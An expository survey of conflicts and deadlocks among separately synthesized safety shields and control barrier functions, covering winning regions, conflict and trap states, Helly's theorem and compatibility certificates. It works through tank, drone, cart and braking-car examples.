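# Conflicts and deadlocks among independently synthesized safety shields

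## What a safety shield is and why several are built separately

A safety shield is a program that stands between a decision-making system and its environment and blocks actions that could lead to a violation of a safety property. The system is usually a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Ordinary learning algorithms do not prevent the agent from trying harmful actions, during training or afterwards. To build a shield, an engineer writes down a model of the environment and a property such as "the tank never overflows", and an algorithm computes from these which actions are acceptable in each state. The computation does not use the agent's inner workings, so the guarantee covers a badly trained agent as well as a good one, provided the model is correct.

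Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed shields for hardware designs too complex to verify as a whole. Their example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The full controller may have to handle sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but a small added circuit can guarantee a few rules, such as never giving both roads a green light at the same time. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, attached the same kind of component to a learning agent.

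### The safety game and its winning region

Shield synthesis models the agent and its environment as two players in a safety game with a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$. In state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the environment then picks the next state from a nonempty set $T(s,a)$ of possible outcomes. Some states are bad, and the agent wins if the play, the infinite sequence of resulting states, never enters one. The model contains no probabilities, so the agent must guard against a rare gust of wind as much as a common one. An absolute guarantee requires this caution, even though it is sometimes excessive.

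Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the game with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the tank is still safe, but opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out. The shield therefore has to forbid opening the valve at any level above 93 litres.

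The algorithm finds such points by working backwards. It starts with $W_0$, the set of all states that are not bad, and repeatedly removes the states from which no action is safe:

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{for some action } a,\ T(s,a) \subseteq W_i \,\}$$

Each removal can lead to others, because an action that looked safe may have the removed state among its possible outcomes. The set is finite, so the process eventually stops. The remaining states form the winning region $W$, from which the agent can maintain the property forever, whatever the environment does. In the tank, the first pass removes the states with 98 litres or more in which the valve has to stay open for at least another second. The second pass removes those with 96 litres or more in which it has to stay open for at least another two seconds. A state with 94 litres and a closed valve survives, since the agent can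 leave the valve closed. Opening the valve there is unsafe, because it could lead to a state with 96 litres and two seconds to go, which the second pass removed.

A shield is a rule $\sigma$ that gives, for each state in the winning region, a non-empty set of allowed actions, all of which keep the play inside the region. There can be many such rules for one property. The maximally permissive shield is the one that allows every action that any correct shield would allow:

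$$\sigma^*(s) = \{\, a : T(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}$$

The maximally permissive shield is unique, and Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe it as the union of all shields for the property. The union is safe because an action from any correct shield leads only to states in $W$, and from there the agent can continue in any safe way. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) recounts the classical result that this shield needs no memory of earlier states and takes time of order $|S| \cdot |A|$ to compute. So two engineers who start from the same model and property will arrive at the same maximally permissive shield.

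Uniqueness holds for absolute safety but does not extend much further. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that once a bad event is allowed to happen with some probability, no shield can in general be both safe and maximally permissive. In their counterexample, the accepted probability is 0.5, and chance leads the agent into one of two states, each of which offers a risky action. An agent that would take the risk in only one of the states stays within the limit, but one that would take it in both is certain to cause the bad event. The shield's decision can depend only on the path so far, which does not show what the agent would have done in the other state, so the shield must either forbid acceptable behavior or permit too much risk.

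### At least one action must remain

By definition, a shield must always allow at least one action, and the trouble with multiple shields comes from this requirement. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) write in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that a winning strategy "always permits at least one action along every play it allows". Alshiekh and colleagues also require this for a shield to be correct.

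Without this clause, a rule that forbade everything would count as safe, because a play that never continues never reaches a bad state. Some older methods of runtime enforcement halt a program when it is about to break a rule. Bloem and colleagues reject this for their setting, where the circuit must produce an output at every step. Halting is also unsuitable for most physical systems, since a car at speed, for example, keeps moving even if its controller has no allowed action left.

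A single shield always has a safe action available because it keeps the play inside the winning region, where every state has, by construction, an action whose outcomes all stay in the region. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude from this that their shield cannot deadlock. Their argument covers only one winning region from one game, so it doesn't guarantee that two shields built from separate games will avoid deadlock when combined.

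### Pre-shields, post-shields and present use

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it with an allowed action if it is not on the list. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as input. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but a careless set-up can slow learning because the agent may receive a reward for an action it did not choose. Some papers use these terms differently. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025), a pre-shield is used during training and a post-shield during deployment.

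The difference matters when there are several shields. If two post-shields run in series, one may pick a replacement action that the other forbids. Combining lists of allowed actions is safer. Heck and colleagues show how to recover such a list from a post-shield by collecting the choices it leaves unchanged.

Shielding is still more common in research than in products. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and reports that applications began with computer games and have only recently reached robotics and autonomous driving. In its demonstration with a delivery drone, the shielded agent never collided and learned its task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) attributes the limited uptake to missing software and the effort of writing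 models. It presents TempestPy, a library that computes a shield and connects it to Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for learning environments, as either a pre-shield or a post-shield. Because TempestPy lists every state explicitly, it only works for small state spaces. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for systems with continuous quantities such as speed. The tool divides the state space into grid cells and solves the safety game on them. It estimates by simulation which cells can follow which, so it can miss a rare outcome. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner extend the method to limits on acceleration and jerk, which require the shield to store a few past positions.

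### Why engineers solve several games

Shields are independently synthesized when engineers solve a separate game for each property or each agent, without taking the other games into account. With one game per property, each game has its own set of bad states and often its own model, which leaves out whatever is irrelevant to that property. With one game per agent, each game covers what that agent can observe, and the other agents are part of the environment.

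The simple alternative is a single game in which a state is bad if it violates any of the properties. The main objection is that the algorithm above takes time proportional to the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling study a platoon of ten cars, described by ten velocities and nine distances. If each variable took just 20 values, the joint game would have $20^{19}$ states, more than $10^{24}$. A game for a single car that observes its own velocity, the velocity of the car ahead and the distance between them would have 8,000. In their case studies, separate shields cut the computation from hours to seconds. Properties can also require extra state, such as the three-second count for the valve, which further multiplies the number of states in a joint game.

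Shields are also built separately because designers may not know in advance which combination of requirements will apply. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it drives. With 20 possible requirements there are $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million, and computing a shield for each in advance is infeasible. Computing 20 shields, one per requirement, is easy, and the robot's software can then combine the ones it needs while driving.

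Shields may also be built separately because a machine's components come from different suppliers. Bloem and colleagues point out that a buyer often cannot inspect a third-party component, because the source code is not available, but that a shield can still enforce rules on the component's output. They add that certifying a small shield may be simpler than certifying the complex design behind it. Their argument is about one shield around one third-party component, but it extends easily to a machine with several such components, where each supplier has computed and certified its own shield and the integrator would rather not rework any of them.

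### The intersection rule

The naive way to combine shields is to allow only what all of them allow. For two shields $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the combined rule is

$$\sigma(s) = \sigma_1(s) \cap \sigma_2(s)$$

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling call shields compatible if every state has at least one action that all the shields allow, and they define the combination of shields only for compatible shields.

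The rule is sound as long as the common set is non-empty. Suppose the play starts in a state $s$ that lies in both winning regions. Any action from the common set belongs to both $\sigma_1(s)$ and $\sigma_2(s)$, so every outcome lies in both winning regions, and the same reasoning applies at the next state. Every step therefore satisfies both shields, so the play never violates either property.

In the tank example, suppose one team computes a shield against overflow and another computes a shield against running dry, both with the three-second rule in their model. The overflow shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The dry-run shield forbids closing it below 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds without inflow. The overflow shield requires a closed valve only near the top of the tank, and the dry-run shield requires an open valve only near the bottom, so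 in a 100-litre tank there is always an action that both allow.

It helps if both shields are maximally permissive. Suppose instead that, whenever the valve is free to move, the dry-run shield permits only an open valve below 60 litres and the overflow shield permits only a closed valve above 40. Each shield enforces its own property, but at 50 litres they have no permitted action in common, even though both opening and closing the valve would be harmless. Maximally permissive shields avoid such needless conflicts. Corsi and colleagues prove that every controller that keeps both properties and never runs out of actions chooses only from the intersection of the two maximally permissive shields. The intersection therefore never excludes an action that a correct joint shield would allow, but it can be empty or allow actions that a correct joint shield would exclude.

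The second possibility can arise in the same example if the tank holds only 7 litres and everything else stays the same. Both teams can still compute a correct shield, because keeping the valve closed prevents overflow and keeping it open prevents the tank from running dry. But if the level is at 1 litre and the valve is closed and free to move, the two shields conflict. The overflow shield forbids opening the valve, because 6 more litres would fill the tank. The dry-run shield forbids keeping it closed, because the last litre could drain within a second. Each shield still allows one action, but they have no allowed action in common.

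## States where no action is allowed by every shield

The 7-litre tank with 1 litre left and its valve closed is in a conflict state. For shields $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ with winning regions $W_1, \dots, W_n$, a state $s$ is a conflict state if

$$s \in W_1 \cap \dots \cap W_n \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma_1(s) \cap \dots \cap \sigma_n(s) = \emptyset$$

The first condition excludes states in which one of the properties can no longer be satisfied. If the tank will overflow whatever the valve does, the overflow shield would have no correct action to allow even if it were the only shield.

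Compatible shields always have an action in common. Brorholt and colleagues require this in every state of the model, but safety requires it only in states the system can reach by taking common actions, so an engineer may check only those states. Some check is still necessary because their theorem that separately computed shields combine into a safe one assumes that the combination exists.

An empty set of allowed actions is easy to overlook because it satisfies many statements about safety. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) presents a method for agents that cannot observe their full state. The method splits the model into parts, computes a shield for each part and intersects the allowed sets. For a maze with 401 states, it finished in 27 minutes, while the computation of a single shield timed out. The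 paper proves that no sequence of steps allowed by the combined shield ever reaches a forbidden state. If the intersection is empty, the shield allows no further steps and the theorem holds trivially. The algorithm returns the intersection whether or not it is empty. One of the splits the paper suggests separates fuel tracking from collision avoidance. With that split, a rover could run so low on fuel that the only route to a charging station within its range led through an obstacle, and its two shields would then have no action in common.

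### A drone in a valley

A drone has to cross a mountain range, either through a valley or by a detour around the mountains. In the valley it can only continue, and the environment then determines whether the way ahead is clear or the drone ends up in a squeeze, with another aircraft just above it and the ground just below. In the squeeze it can either climb and collide with the aircraft or descend and collide with the ground.

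| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| start | valley | valley |
| start | detour | clear |
| valley | continue | squeeze, clear |
| squeeze | climb | traffic crash |
| squeeze | descend | terrain crash |
| clear | stay | clear |
| traffic crash | stay | traffic crash |
| terrain crash | stay | terrain crash |

One team computes a shield against hitting terrain and another computes a shield against hitting traffic. Both use this model, but each marks as bad only the crash its shield is meant to prevent. In the terrain game, the algorithm starts with the five states other than the terrain crash and checks whether each has a safe action. All five do, even the squeeze, because climbing there leads to the traffic crash, which is not a bad state in this game. The winning region therefore consists of these five states. The traffic game is the same with the two crashes swapped.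 The maximally permissive shields are as follows.

| State | Terrain shield allows | Traffic shield allows | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | valley, detour | valley, detour | valley, detour |
| valley | continue | continue | continue |
| squeeze | climb | descend | nothing |
| clear | stay | stay | stay |
| traffic crash | stay | (outside winning region) | |
| terrain crash | (outside winning region) | stay | |

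The squeeze is a conflict state. Each shield has an allowed action there only because the failure that the other team's shield is meant to prevent counts as safe in its own game. In the terrain model, a drone that has hit another aircraft stays in the collision state forever and so never touches the ground.

Whether the two shields let the drone into the valley depends on this odd assumption about a wrecked drone, a modelling detail that neither team had much reason to care about. If the terrain team had modelled the fall of the wreck, so that the traffic crash led to the terrain crash, the algorithm would have removed the traffic crash in its first pass, the squeeze in its second, and the valley in its third, because the environment can choose the squeeze from the valley. The terrain shield would then have allowed only the detour at the start, and the drone would never have reached the conflict.

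Better shields cannot help once the drone is in the squeeze. Both shields are maximally permissive, and for such shields a conflict state is always a lost state. If an action is missing from $\sigma_i^*(s)$, one of its possible outcomes lies outside $W_i$, and from there the environment can force a violation of property $i$. In a conflict state every action is missing from at least one shield, so no controller can guarantee all the properties. The drone has to avoid the conflict at the start, where both shields allow it to enter the valley even though the environment can force the conflict from there.

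### Three or more shields

Checking shields in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose a drone can climb, turn or descend. The terrain shield allows it to climb or turn, the traffic shield allows it to turn or descend, and a third shield, which keeps it out of restricted airspace, allows it to climb or descend. No action is allowed by all three shields, even though any two of them have one in common.

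Checking larger groups of shields can still miss a conflict. Suppose there are $k$ actions and $k$ shields, and each shield forbids exactly one action, with no two forbidding the same one. Then any $k-1$ of the shields allow a common action, even though all $k$ together allow none. However, every conflict includes a conflicting group with at most as many shields as there are actions, because one shield is enough to rule out each action.

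When there are finitely many actions, intersecting the sets allowed by all the shields takes little computation and shows whether any action remains. Testing the shields only in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more. This mistake is more likely when shields arrive one at a time and a supplier tests each new shield separately against each existing one. The supplier should instead test the new shield against the intersection of the sets the existing shields allow.

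Pairwise checks are sufficient if each shield allows an interval of values for a single number, such as an acceleration. Let $L$ be the largest of the lower limits and $U$ the smallest of the upper limits. The interval that starts at $L$ and the one that ends at $U$ have a point in common, so $L \le U$, and every value between $L$ and $U$ lies in all the intervals. This is the one-dimensional case of Helly's theorem, a classical result in geometry. It says that if a finite family of convex sets in $d$-dimensional space has at least $d+1$ members, and every $d+1$ of them share a point, then they all share a point. (A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.)

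For a car that chooses both an acceleration $u_1$ and a steering value $u_2$, shields must therefore be checked three at a time. The requirements $u_1 \ge 1$, $u_2 \ge 1$ and $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$ are compatible in pairs but not together, since the first two make the sum at least 2. Pairwise checks can fail even for a single number if a shield's allowed set is not convex. With an obstacle straight ahead, for example, one shield may allow a swerve to the left or right but nothing in between. If a second shield forbids steering left and a third forbids steering right, any two of the three are compatible, but all three together are not.

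### What a conflict looks like to the software

With pre-shields, the agent receives an empty list of actions. Learning software often enforces such a list by lowering the scores of forbidden actions before converting all the scores into probabilities. If it lowers them to minus infinity and every action is forbidden, the conversion divides zero by zero, and the result is a deadlock in which the program stops or passes on an invalid value. If it subtracts a large constant instead, the differences between the scores stay the same, so the program keeps running and the agent chooses exactly as it would without any shield.

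A chain of post-shields never produces an empty list, because the post-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues always outputs a single action. The synthesis algorithm arbitrarily picks the replacement for an unsafe choice in advance. Suppose the drone is in the squeeze and its choice passes through the terrain shield first and the traffic shield second. If the agent chooses to climb, the terrain shield leaves the action unchanged and the traffic shield changes it to descend. If the agent chooses to descend, the terrain shield changes the action to climb and the traffic shield changes it back. The drone hits the ground in both cases. With the shields in the opposite order, it hits the other aircraft. The last shield in the chain always prevails, so the order of the shields sets a priority that perhaps nobody chose. The logs will show that both shields worked as specified.

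Sending the result back to the first shield for another check does not fix this. If no action is allowed by both shields, they keep replacing each other's actions indefinitely.

Chained post-shields can fail in this way even when they are compatible. Suppose one shield allows $\{a,b\}$ and replaces any other action with $a$, while the other allows $\{b,c\}$ and replaces any other action with $c$. If the agent chooses $a$, the first shield passes it and the second changes it to $c$, which the first shield forbids. With a feedback loop, the action alternates between $a$ and $c$ and never reaches $b$, which both shields allow. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield takes the first safe one. If the ranking is $a$, $c$, $b$, the first shield still picks $a$ and the second still picks $c$.

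Cano and colleagues define a post-shield more generally, as a rule that returns a set of actions. It returns only the agent's choice if that is permitted, and otherwise all the permitted alternatives. Intersecting these sets can still miss an action that every shield allows. In the example, the first shield returns only $a$ and the second returns $b$ and $c$, so the intersection is empty even though both shields allow $b$. The software has to intersect the full lists of allowed actions before it picks one. These lists are available because, as Cano and colleagues point out, pre-shields and post-shields both come from the same maximally permissive strategy. Intersecting the full lists gives $b$ in the compatible case and an empty set in the squeeze, which the software can at least detect.

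### Control barrier functions

An acceleration or a motor torque can take any value in a range, so a shield cannot list the allowed actions one by one. Control engineers handle this case with control barrier functions. They describe the system by the equation

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the control input, $f$ is the drift (how the state changes when the input is zero), and $g$ describes the effect of the input. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. It is a control barrier function if in every state some available input satisfies

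$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x) + \nabla h(x) \cdot g(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant called the gain. The condition allows the safety margin $h$ to shrink at a rate at most proportional to its current value, so $h$ stays at or above $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$ and never becomes negative.

In a given state, the condition is a linear inequality in $u$. If $u is a single number, the inequality is normally a lower or an upper bound. The inputs that satisfy it correspond to a shield's allowed actions. Many times per second, a safety filter solves a quadratic program to find the input closest to the controller's proposed input, subject to the inequalities from all the barriers and the motor limits. If no input satisfies all these constraints, the program is infeasible and the filter has no input to return.

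For example, a cart on a rail takes its forward speed $u$ as input. An obstacle stands 1 metre ahead, and another cart, 1 metre behind, approaches at 3 metres per second. One barrier function is the gap behind and the other is the gap ahead, both with a gain of 1 per second. The gap behind changes at the rate $u - 3$, so the first barrier requires $u - 3 \ge -1$, or $u \ge 2$. The gap ahead changes at the rate $-u$, so the second requires $-u \ge -1$, or $u \le 1$. No speed satisfies both barriers, although either alone would be easy to satisfy.

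A higher gain only postpones this conflict. With a gain of 2, the bounds are $u \ge 1$ and $u \le 2$, so the filter has a solution. A solution exists as long as the gain times the distance between the other cart and the obstacle is at least 3. That distance is shrinking towards zero, so every gain eventually fails. Practical filters often relax one of the constraints so that a solution always exists, but this makes a violation possible.

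Conflicts like this require drift, which is motion that occurs even when the input is zero. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, list conditions under which the quadratic program is certain to have a solution, one of which is that $f(x) = 0$ everywhere. A zero input then leaves every $h$ unchanged, so each inequality becomes $0 \ge -\alpha h$, which is true throughout the safe set. In the rail example, the drift is the motion of the other cart. The same applies to finite sets of actions. If the drone could hover in the squeeze and both shields allowed it, there would be no conflict.

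Reis and colleagues use the word "deadlock" for a different failure, in which a robot comes to rest at the edge of an obstacle because the pull of its goal and the safety constraint balance out. The quadratic program has a solution at every moment, so the robot always has a safe input, but it never reaches its goal. Similarly, two robots that wait for each other forever are stuck even though both still have safe inputs.

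### Tests for a single state

A solver can check whether the constraints are compatible in a given state by trying to solve the quadratic program. To repair a conflict, an engineer needs to know more, such as which constraints cause it.

Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, state an exact test for unlimited inputs. Write each constraint as $c_i + d_i \cdot u \ge 0$. The constraints are compatible if and only if, for all non-negative weights $\lambda_i$,

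$$\sum_i \lambda_i d_i = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad \sum_i \lambda_i c_i \ge 0$$

Thus, if the constraints conflict, some weighted sum of them cancels the input and leaves a contradiction. For the cart, the constraints $u - 2 \ge 0$ and $1 - u \ge 0$ add up to $-1 \ge 0$.

Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, turn the yes-or-no answer into a number and include the limits of the motors. They call it the feasibility reserve. For a set $U$ of available inputs, it is

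$$M = \min_{\lambda} \Big[ \sum_i \lambda_i c_i + \max_{u \in U} \Big( \sum_i \lambda_i d_i \Big) \cdot u \Big]$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The constraints are compatible exactly when $M \ge 0$. The first term measures how much the constraints demand and the second how much the motors can supply. For a cart whose speed can range from $-3$ to $3$, the minimum is at equal weights, where the input cancels, and the reserve is $-0.5$. A motor ten times as strong would leave it at $-0.5$, because the two constraints pull in opposite directions. Sah and Keshavan also prove that, in the standard construction, changing the gains affects only the demand and never the supply.

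Their analysis also shows that if the robots together have $m$ input dimensions, the worst irreducible conflict contains at most $m + 1$ constraints, however many there are in total, as Helly's theorem would suggest. In 94% of 52 simulated conflicts, the method identified an interaction whose relaxation made the program feasible again. Sah and Keshavan also use the reserve to divide shared constraints among robots, so that the robot with the smallest margin has as much room as possible. This reduced infeasible control steps from about 50% to 6.2%, and runs with a safety violation from 118 of 160 to 24 of 160 (15%). A positive reserve at one instant does not imply a positive reserve later.

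Several constraints often act on the same input direction, and testing whether one action can satisfy them all then becomes a comparison of intervals. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) group the constraints by direction and check that the largest lower bound in each group does not exceed the smallest upper bound. If the motor limits can be written as separate limits on each direction, they enter the same comparison. Their main example is an aircraft with limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. These give six constraints but only two directions, because sideslip and load depend on the rudder in the same way. A filter that enforced only the limits on roll rate and sideslip let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. A filter with all six constraints kept all three quantities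 within their limits in a 30-second simulation, with a peak load of 0.00771 g. The simulation used a nonlinear model of the aircraft, while the proofs apply to a linear one, so the result is evidence that the method tolerates some modelling error but does not guarantee it.

### Certificates for a whole region

A conflict detected at run time may be impossible to repair, so it is better to rule out conflicts beforehand across a whole region of states. Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, define robust compatibility, which requires that in every state a single input satisfies all the inequalities with a margin of at least $\eta > 0$. The margin makes it possible to check the region by testing a finite grid of states. If the constraints can change only slowly from one state to the next, a large enough margin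 at a grid point also covers the states around it. However, the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of state variables.

For linear systems with linear limits, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues avoid the grid. Their interval comparisons describe the compatible states as a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and a linear program can check whether it contains all the states the filter is supposed to handle. Their example is an object with position $x_1$ and speed $x_2$, whose acceleration $u$ must lie between $-2$ and $2$. A limit on position does not involve $u$ directly, so they use a high-order barrier function, which applies the barrier condition twice in a row with two gains. In the original design, the filter is supposed to handle the state with position 2 and speed $-2.8$, but one of the five constraints there requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, which is above the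 maximum of 2.

Here the conflict is between a constraint and the motor's limits, and it is a modelling error. A safety game that included those limits would have left this state out of the winning region. Raising the final gain would not fix the design, because at speed $-3$ and the same position the safety margin is zero and the required acceleration is 3 regardless of the gain. The paper's solution is to halve the first gain of the two position constraints, which excludes such high speeds. A final gain of at least $7/19$, about 0.37, then guarantees that the filter has a solution, and this guarantee holds for all future time because the filter also keeps the system inside the certified region.

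Without further conditions, finding an allowed input at every corner of a region does not guarantee that one exists everywhere inside it. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2025), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, give an example with one state variable $x$ between 0 and 3 and an input $u$ between 0 and 10. The constraints require $u \ge x$ and $(x-4)^2\,u \le 10 - x$. At $x = 0$, inputs up to 0.625 are allowed, and at $x = 3$, inputs from 3 to 7 are allowed. At the midpoint, $x = 1.5$, no input is allowed because it would have to be at least 1.5 and at most 1.36.

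The paper offers three certificates that extend compatibility from the corners to the states between them. All three assume that the constraints curve in a suitable way as the state changes. The first applies when each input pushes all the constraints in the same direction at any given corner, and it only requires intersecting intervals. The second requires a single input that works at every corner, which can be found with one linear program. The third mixes the inputs from the corners in the same proportions as the states. Linear systems with linear limits need no further test for this, but other systems must pass one for every pair of corners. The certificates are sufficient but not necessary, so the constraints may still be compatible if all three fail.

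The single-input certificate works for three connected rooms with a heater valve each, where every room has to stay between 25 and 30 °C while it is $-1$ °C outside. In the linear program's solution, all three valves are set to 0.78, which satisfies all six constraints throughout that range. Another of the paper's examples has no such common input, because the input has to lie between $-1$ and $-0.9$ at one corner and between 0.9 and 1 at another. The system is linear, however, so a mixture of the corner inputs is still valid everywhere in between.

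### Building compatibility in

Cohen and colleagues also design barriers that cannot conflict, for systems in which every limited quantity has a fixed minimum and maximum. They assume that there are as many limited quantities as inputs, and that the inputs can influence each quantity independently. Each quantity then produces a lower and an upper bound on the same combination of inputs, and the upper bound always exceeds the lower one by a positive constant times the distance between the quantity's maximum and minimum. Bounds for different quantities cannot conflict because they act in independent directions. This design does not cover the cart on the rail, because the limit behind the cart moves.

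The method was tested on a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane and has two inputs, total thrust and turning moment. The filter keeps the drone's height and tilt within limits. The tilt has to stay below 90 degrees because a drone on its side cannot change its height with thrust. Limiting height and tilt uses both inputs, so it is hard to limit horizontal position as well. The more serious restriction is that the proof assumes unlimited inputs, so the filter may find a solution that the drone's motors cannot carry out.

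In *SOS Construction of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Schneeberger, Dörfler and Mastellone (2023) compute several barrier functions together and require a single controller to satisfy all of them. They use sum-of-squares programming, a technique that proves a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The resulting barriers are compatible by design but not independent, so a team that receives finished barriers from different suppliers cannot use the method without redoing the suppliers' work.

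Barriers are easier to make compatible when they are alternatives. *SafeSpace* (2026) takes the union of several safe sets, so the system may move between them as long as it is always in at least one. Only the barriers active in the current state then have to be compatible. This suits a system that can satisfy one requirement in several ways, but it does not help the drone in the valley, which has to avoid both the terrain and the traffic.

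*Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) moves the test into the control loop. At every time step, the controller calculates the margin, which is how far the current distance constraints are from a conflict given the limits on acceleration. It then uses a model to predict the margin one step ahead for a small number of possible accelerations, and uses these predictions to select the command it passes to the safety filter. This can steer a robot away from a conflict that is one step away. The drone at the start is two steps away from the squeeze, so a one-step prediction would show it in the valley, where both shields still allow it to continue.

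## Regions that look safe to each shield but cannot be kept

The valley is a trap state. Both shields allow the drone to continue, so a check for conflicts does not flag it, but the environment can then choose the squeeze. In general, a trap state lies in every shield's winning region and has at least one action that all the shields allow, but the environment can force a conflict state no matter which allowed actions the agent takes.

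Testing can easily miss a trap, because the environment can force the conflict but doesn't have to. If traffic in the valley is rare, the drone could fly through it a thousand times without meeting any.

### The joint winning region

The joint winning region $J$ contains the states from which the agent can keep all the properties together forever. It always lies inside the intersection of the separate winning regions. From any state in $J$, some strategy keeps all the properties whatever the environment does. That strategy keeps property 1 in particular, so the state belongs to $W_1$, and the same reasoning places it in every other winning region. Therefore

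$$J \subseteq W_1 \cap \dots \cap W_n$$

However, a state can be in both $W_1$ and $W_2$ without being in $J$. It belongs to $W_1$ if some strategy keeps property 1 from there, and to $W_2$ if some strategy keeps property 2, but these may be different strategies and the agent can follow only one. From the valley, the drone can avoid ever hitting the ground by climbing in the squeeze, or avoid ever hitting the other aircraft by descending there. Both winning regions contain the start, the valley, the squeeze and the clear state, while $J$ contains only the start and the clear state.

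If the shields are maximally permissive, every state in the intersection but outside $J$ is either a conflict state or a trap. If the agent could avoid conflict states forever from such a state by taking only common actions, every shield would allow every step, so the agent would satisfy all the properties and the state would belong to $J$. The agent therefore has no such strategy outside $J$. Since one of the two players in a safety game always has a winning strategy, the environment can force a conflict.

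This also means that traps can exist only if there are conflict states. If every state in the intersection has a common action, the intersection equals $J$, which is why the compatibility condition of Brorholt and colleagues is sufficient.

The gap can be as large as the intersection, as in the 7-litre tank, where $J$ is empty. While the valve is closed, the environment can drain the tank to exactly 1 litre, where the shields conflict. If the valve is open, the controller must eventually close it to prevent an overflow, and the environment can then drain the tank to 1 litre. Two teams could each deliver a correct shield for this tank even though no controller can run it safely.

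### A braking car

A car drives towards a wall. Its state is the distance $d$ to the wall in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per step, both whole numbers. In each step the car picks an acceleration $a$. Its speed becomes $v' = v + a$, which cannot be negative, and it moves $v'$ metres closer to the wall. The brakes can stop the car in a single step.

The position shield keeps the car from reaching the wall by requiring $v' < d$. The comfort shield requires $a$ to be between $-2$ and 2. Each property is easy to keep alone. The position shield can always command a full stop, so its winning region contains every state with $d \ge 1$, even 1 metre from the wall at speed 100. The comfort shield never runs out of actions because the car can always hold its speed. Cano and colleagues use a similar car to show that positions near a wall can become losing once acceleration is limited.

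At $d = 5$ and $v = 6$, the position shield allows speeds up to 4 and the comfort shield allows speeds from 4 to 8. The only speed both allow is $v' = 4$, which takes the car to $d = 1$ with $v = 4$. This is a conflict state, because the position shield requires $v' = 0$ and the comfort shield requires $v'$ to be at least 2. The original state is a trap because the only speed both shields allow leads to this conflict.

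To find all the traps, suppose the car has an even speed $v = 2k$. Under the comfort limit it can lose at most 2 per step, so the hardest braking takes it through the speeds $2k-2$, $2k-4$, and so on down to 2 and then 0. Before it stops, it travels

$$(2k-2) + (2k-4) + \dots + 2 = k(k-1)$$

metres. Any other way of braking within the limit has at least this speed at every step, so it takes the car at least as far. If $d > k(k-1)$, the car stops with at least 1 metre to spare and can stay there forever. If $d \le k(k-1)$, it has to either hit the wall or brake too hard. The car can therefore keep both properties exactly when $d > k(k-1)$. For an odd speed $v = 2k+1$, the same calculation gives $d > k^2$.

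A conflict state is one in which the lowest speed the comfort shield allows, $v - 2$, is greater than the highest speed the position shield allows, $d - 1$. The traps are the states between the conflict states and the joint winning region.

| Speed | Distances with a conflict | Distances with a trap | Distances in the joint winning region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1–2 | none | 3 or more |
| 6 | 1–4 | 5–6 | 7 or more |
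| 10 | 1–8 | 9–20 | 21 or more |
| 20 | 1–18 | 19–90 | 91 or more |
| 40 | 1–38 | 39–380 | 381 or more |

The range of conflicts grows in proportion to the speed, but the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Most of the lost states at high speed are therefore traps.

The two properties need not be about different quantities. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) describes a vehicle heading into the corner between two walls, with one barrier function for each wall. The vehicle's acceleration along each axis is limited to between $-1$ and 1. Each barrier function relies on the vehicle both braking and swerving away from its wall. The two swerves point in opposite directions, so only the braking helps against both walls. If the walls meet at a right angle and the vehicle moves straight at the corner with speed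 1, a distance of 0.25 from the corner is safe under each barrier function alone, but the vehicle needs 0.5 to stop by braking.

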